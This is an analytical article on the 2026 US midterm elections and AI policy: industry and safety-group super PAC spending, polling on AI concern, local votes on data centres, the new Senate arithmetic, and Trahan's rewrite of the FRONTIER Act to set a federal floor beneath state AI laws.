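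Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million on the race of Graham, the industry's candidate, by Citation Needed's count. She lost, as did Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, whom the committees also supported. Democrats whom the industry network had supported, including Moskowitz and McAdams, won. In competitive seats, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which AI network had paid for the advertisements. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, in large part because many of them ran in safe seats.

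### Were they populists?

The candidates' records and backers do not fit well with Gage's description of the spending as a bet on Republicans who shared the MAGA populists' worries about Big Tech. Ricketts is a former governor from one of the richest families in Nebraska, and his clearest link to the populists on AI is that he cosponsored the GUARD Act, Hawley's chatbot bill. Leading the Future also supported Hern, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, so his election could not have counted as a victory for either side's policy. In the Texas 9th, the network spent $98,000 against Briscoe Cain, one of the most combative conservatives in the state legislature.

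Maloy comes closest to sharing the safety advocates' main fear, as she has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. That makes her more a national-security conservative than a populist like Bannon, and the two camps had already proved to be separate coalitions. Stewart appealed to both in his case to Republicans, citing protecting children, defending American workers and keeping advanced technology away from China, but he did not mention loss of control.

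The populists had little to do with this money. No well-known populist is among the listed donors to Defending Our Values, who include Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In March, Humans First had asked politicians to refuse money from Anthropic, though a candidate cannot refuse a super PAC's independent advertising. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic with OpenAI, Altman and Andreessen in the small group of AI interests that had given more than $180 million to influence the election. Bannon would probably also group Anthropic with these donors.

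Other pro-regulation donors worked directly against Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic operatives, tried to make the industry's money a political liability for candidates who took it. All ten of their general-election targets lost. Gage counts 11, but Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists. His defeat removed one of the Republican senators who had sponsored a chatbot bill. Gage warns that the wave makes it hard to say what the groups' spending achieved.

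### What Republican voters think

Republicans are about as uneasy about AI as Democrats are. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* reported that about half of each party said they were more concerned and about a tenth of each said they were more excited. The question measures mood, and someone can be concerned about AI without wanting the government to license it.

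A Gallup poll published in September 2025 came closer to the policy question by including a trade-off that the Future of Life Institute's surveys had left out. It found that 80 per cent of adults wanted government rules on AI safety and data security kept in place even if that meant slower progress. Gold, who reports the poll, does not give the result by party. But Republicans and people who lean towards them make up more than two-fifths of adults, so even if everyone who disagreed had been in that group, about half of the group would still have agreed. The question combines data security with AI safety, though, so someone worried only about stolen passwords could have agreed.

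In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. The first question combines two subjects that the partners need to keep apart, and it does not show which way the issue influenced people's votes. The published figures also cover all voters in a year when the electorate leaned heavily Democratic, so they are weaker evidence about Republicans than Pew's.

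None of the independent polls asked Republicans whether a government agency should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, a power that more than 60 of Trump's allies demanded in a letter to him in May. The closest evidence comes from surveys that the Future of Life Institute paid for.

### The votes on data centres

Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, by Gage's count, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, so the exact number is uncertain, but opponents clearly won most of the measures. The measures reached the ballot in places where opponents had already organised, so the results are a poor estimate of national opinion. Still, Ohio has voted for Trump three times, and it would have been hard for opponents to win so many measures there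 without Republican votes.

Carson treated the data center issue as evidence for his own cause. He told Politico that the public's response to AI safety would force both parties to take a critical stance on technology by 2028, and that Graham's defeat showed "being pro-data center can't help you". The second claim is reasonable, since Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". But people can oppose a data center in their town without having a view on the AI models that companies train elsewhere.

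On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill from the Republican Shelley Moore Capito and others that would change federal permitting and protect households from paying for data centres' electricity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The provisions described there do not cover what AI models can do, so a senator could vote for the bill and tell angry constituents that he had stood up to the AI industry without addressing the models' capabilities.

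Some winners linked opposition to data centres with concern about AI itself. William Lawrence, a Democrat elected in Michigan's 7th District, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. The nearest Republican equivalent is probably Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida. He endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting him. He will probably be more useful to parents' groups than to people worried about superintelligence.

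### Hawley in the minority

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and would hold the Senate by 56 to 44. A recount two days later gave them a 260th House seat. When the new Congress opens in January 2027, Hawley will lose the chairs of the two subcommittees where he held his AI hearings, so he will no longer be able to call a hearing on his own authority, as he did on September 30. Cruz and Thune, who preferred a different bill, will lose more, because they controlled the committee and the calendar that had held back Hawley's testing bill.

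Hawley could also gain influence because 56 Democrats will need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate, whereas in the old Senate they needed 13. Six Republican senators publicly opposed the moratorium in July 2025. Susan Collins has since lost her seat and Blackburn ran for governor of Tennessee, which leaves Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Lisa Murkowski. But small-government conservatives can more easily oppose a ban on state laws than support a new federal regulator, and Paul in particular is unlikely to vote for one. A chatbot law has better prospects, since the GUARD Act already had six Republican cosponsors.

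Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made the same calculation after the election, telling the industry's critics that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". His advice to seek a broad coalition was self-serving but sound. The 60-vote threshold also explains why a network that lost its riskiest races could remain effective, since it needs only to keep enough senators from supporting a bill.

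Democrat Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, like Hawley's bill with Chris Murphy, would let victims of AI-driven hacking sue the companies that built or ran the agents. Hawley's AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor because Dick Durbin did not run for another term.

House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, who had already co-sponsored a bill requiring a kill switch. More than two dozen members had joined by December. They plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. The caucus cannot issue subpoenas or approve legislation. Moran's role shows that Republican interest in frontier models now extends beyond Hawley, though it has grown mostly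 outside the populist wing. Maloy, another Republican, published a legislative outline in November with Beyer and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

Democrats had not agreed on which committee would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some future committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Schumer won re-election as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Without a special panel, a broad AI bill would have to pass through several committees whose chairs each want some control over it.

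Agreement came fastest on China. By the end of November, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress could pass before the new members arrived. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and bar Chinese companies from using them remotely. Humans First and most safety advocates both wanted such controls, though for different reasons, so the partners might win on this policy together.

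### Rewriting the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, written with Trahan, was the leading House bill on the most capable models, with 11 cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of the draft that 203 state lawmakers had opposed in June. As introduced, it would make developers report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The commerce secretary could issue an "emergency order" to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Hawley's testing bill would grant no such power. Under the FRONTIER Act, an administration whose president had called the danger a hoax would hold that power until at least 2029.

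In November Trahan was reworking the bill and was prepared to advance it without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build better ones with little human involvement. This kind of development was one of Amodei's main reasons for asking the industry to slow down.

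The most important change is that the rewritten bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If it gave companies ten days to report a safety incident, for example, it would override a state law that allowed 15 days, as Utah's failed HB 286 would have, but a state could still require a report within three days. Federal law would set a minimum standard, whereas the moratorium and the June draft had tried to set a maximum.

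That would remove the main objection that Hawley, Fiefia and most of the safety groups had raised to every federal proposal since July 2025. It would also deny the industry most of what it wanted from a federal law, because a company selling one model nationwide would still have to satisfy the strictest state. Democrats, who now hold 30 governorships, are likely to write many of the strictest laws, so Republicans who defend state authority on principle would be defending those laws too.

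Obernolte's absence would matter more in the Senate than in the House, where Democrats could pass the bill alone. He was the Republican most closely associated with a federal framework, and Leading the Future had supported him in his June primary as a proven champion on AI. If he rejected a version of the bill, cautious Republican senators would have an easy reason to reject it too.

Trump could also veto a bill that set a federal floor. He had asked for "one Federal Standard", and a floor would let states set stricter rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house. With full attendance and every Democrat in favour, that would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and 30 in the House.
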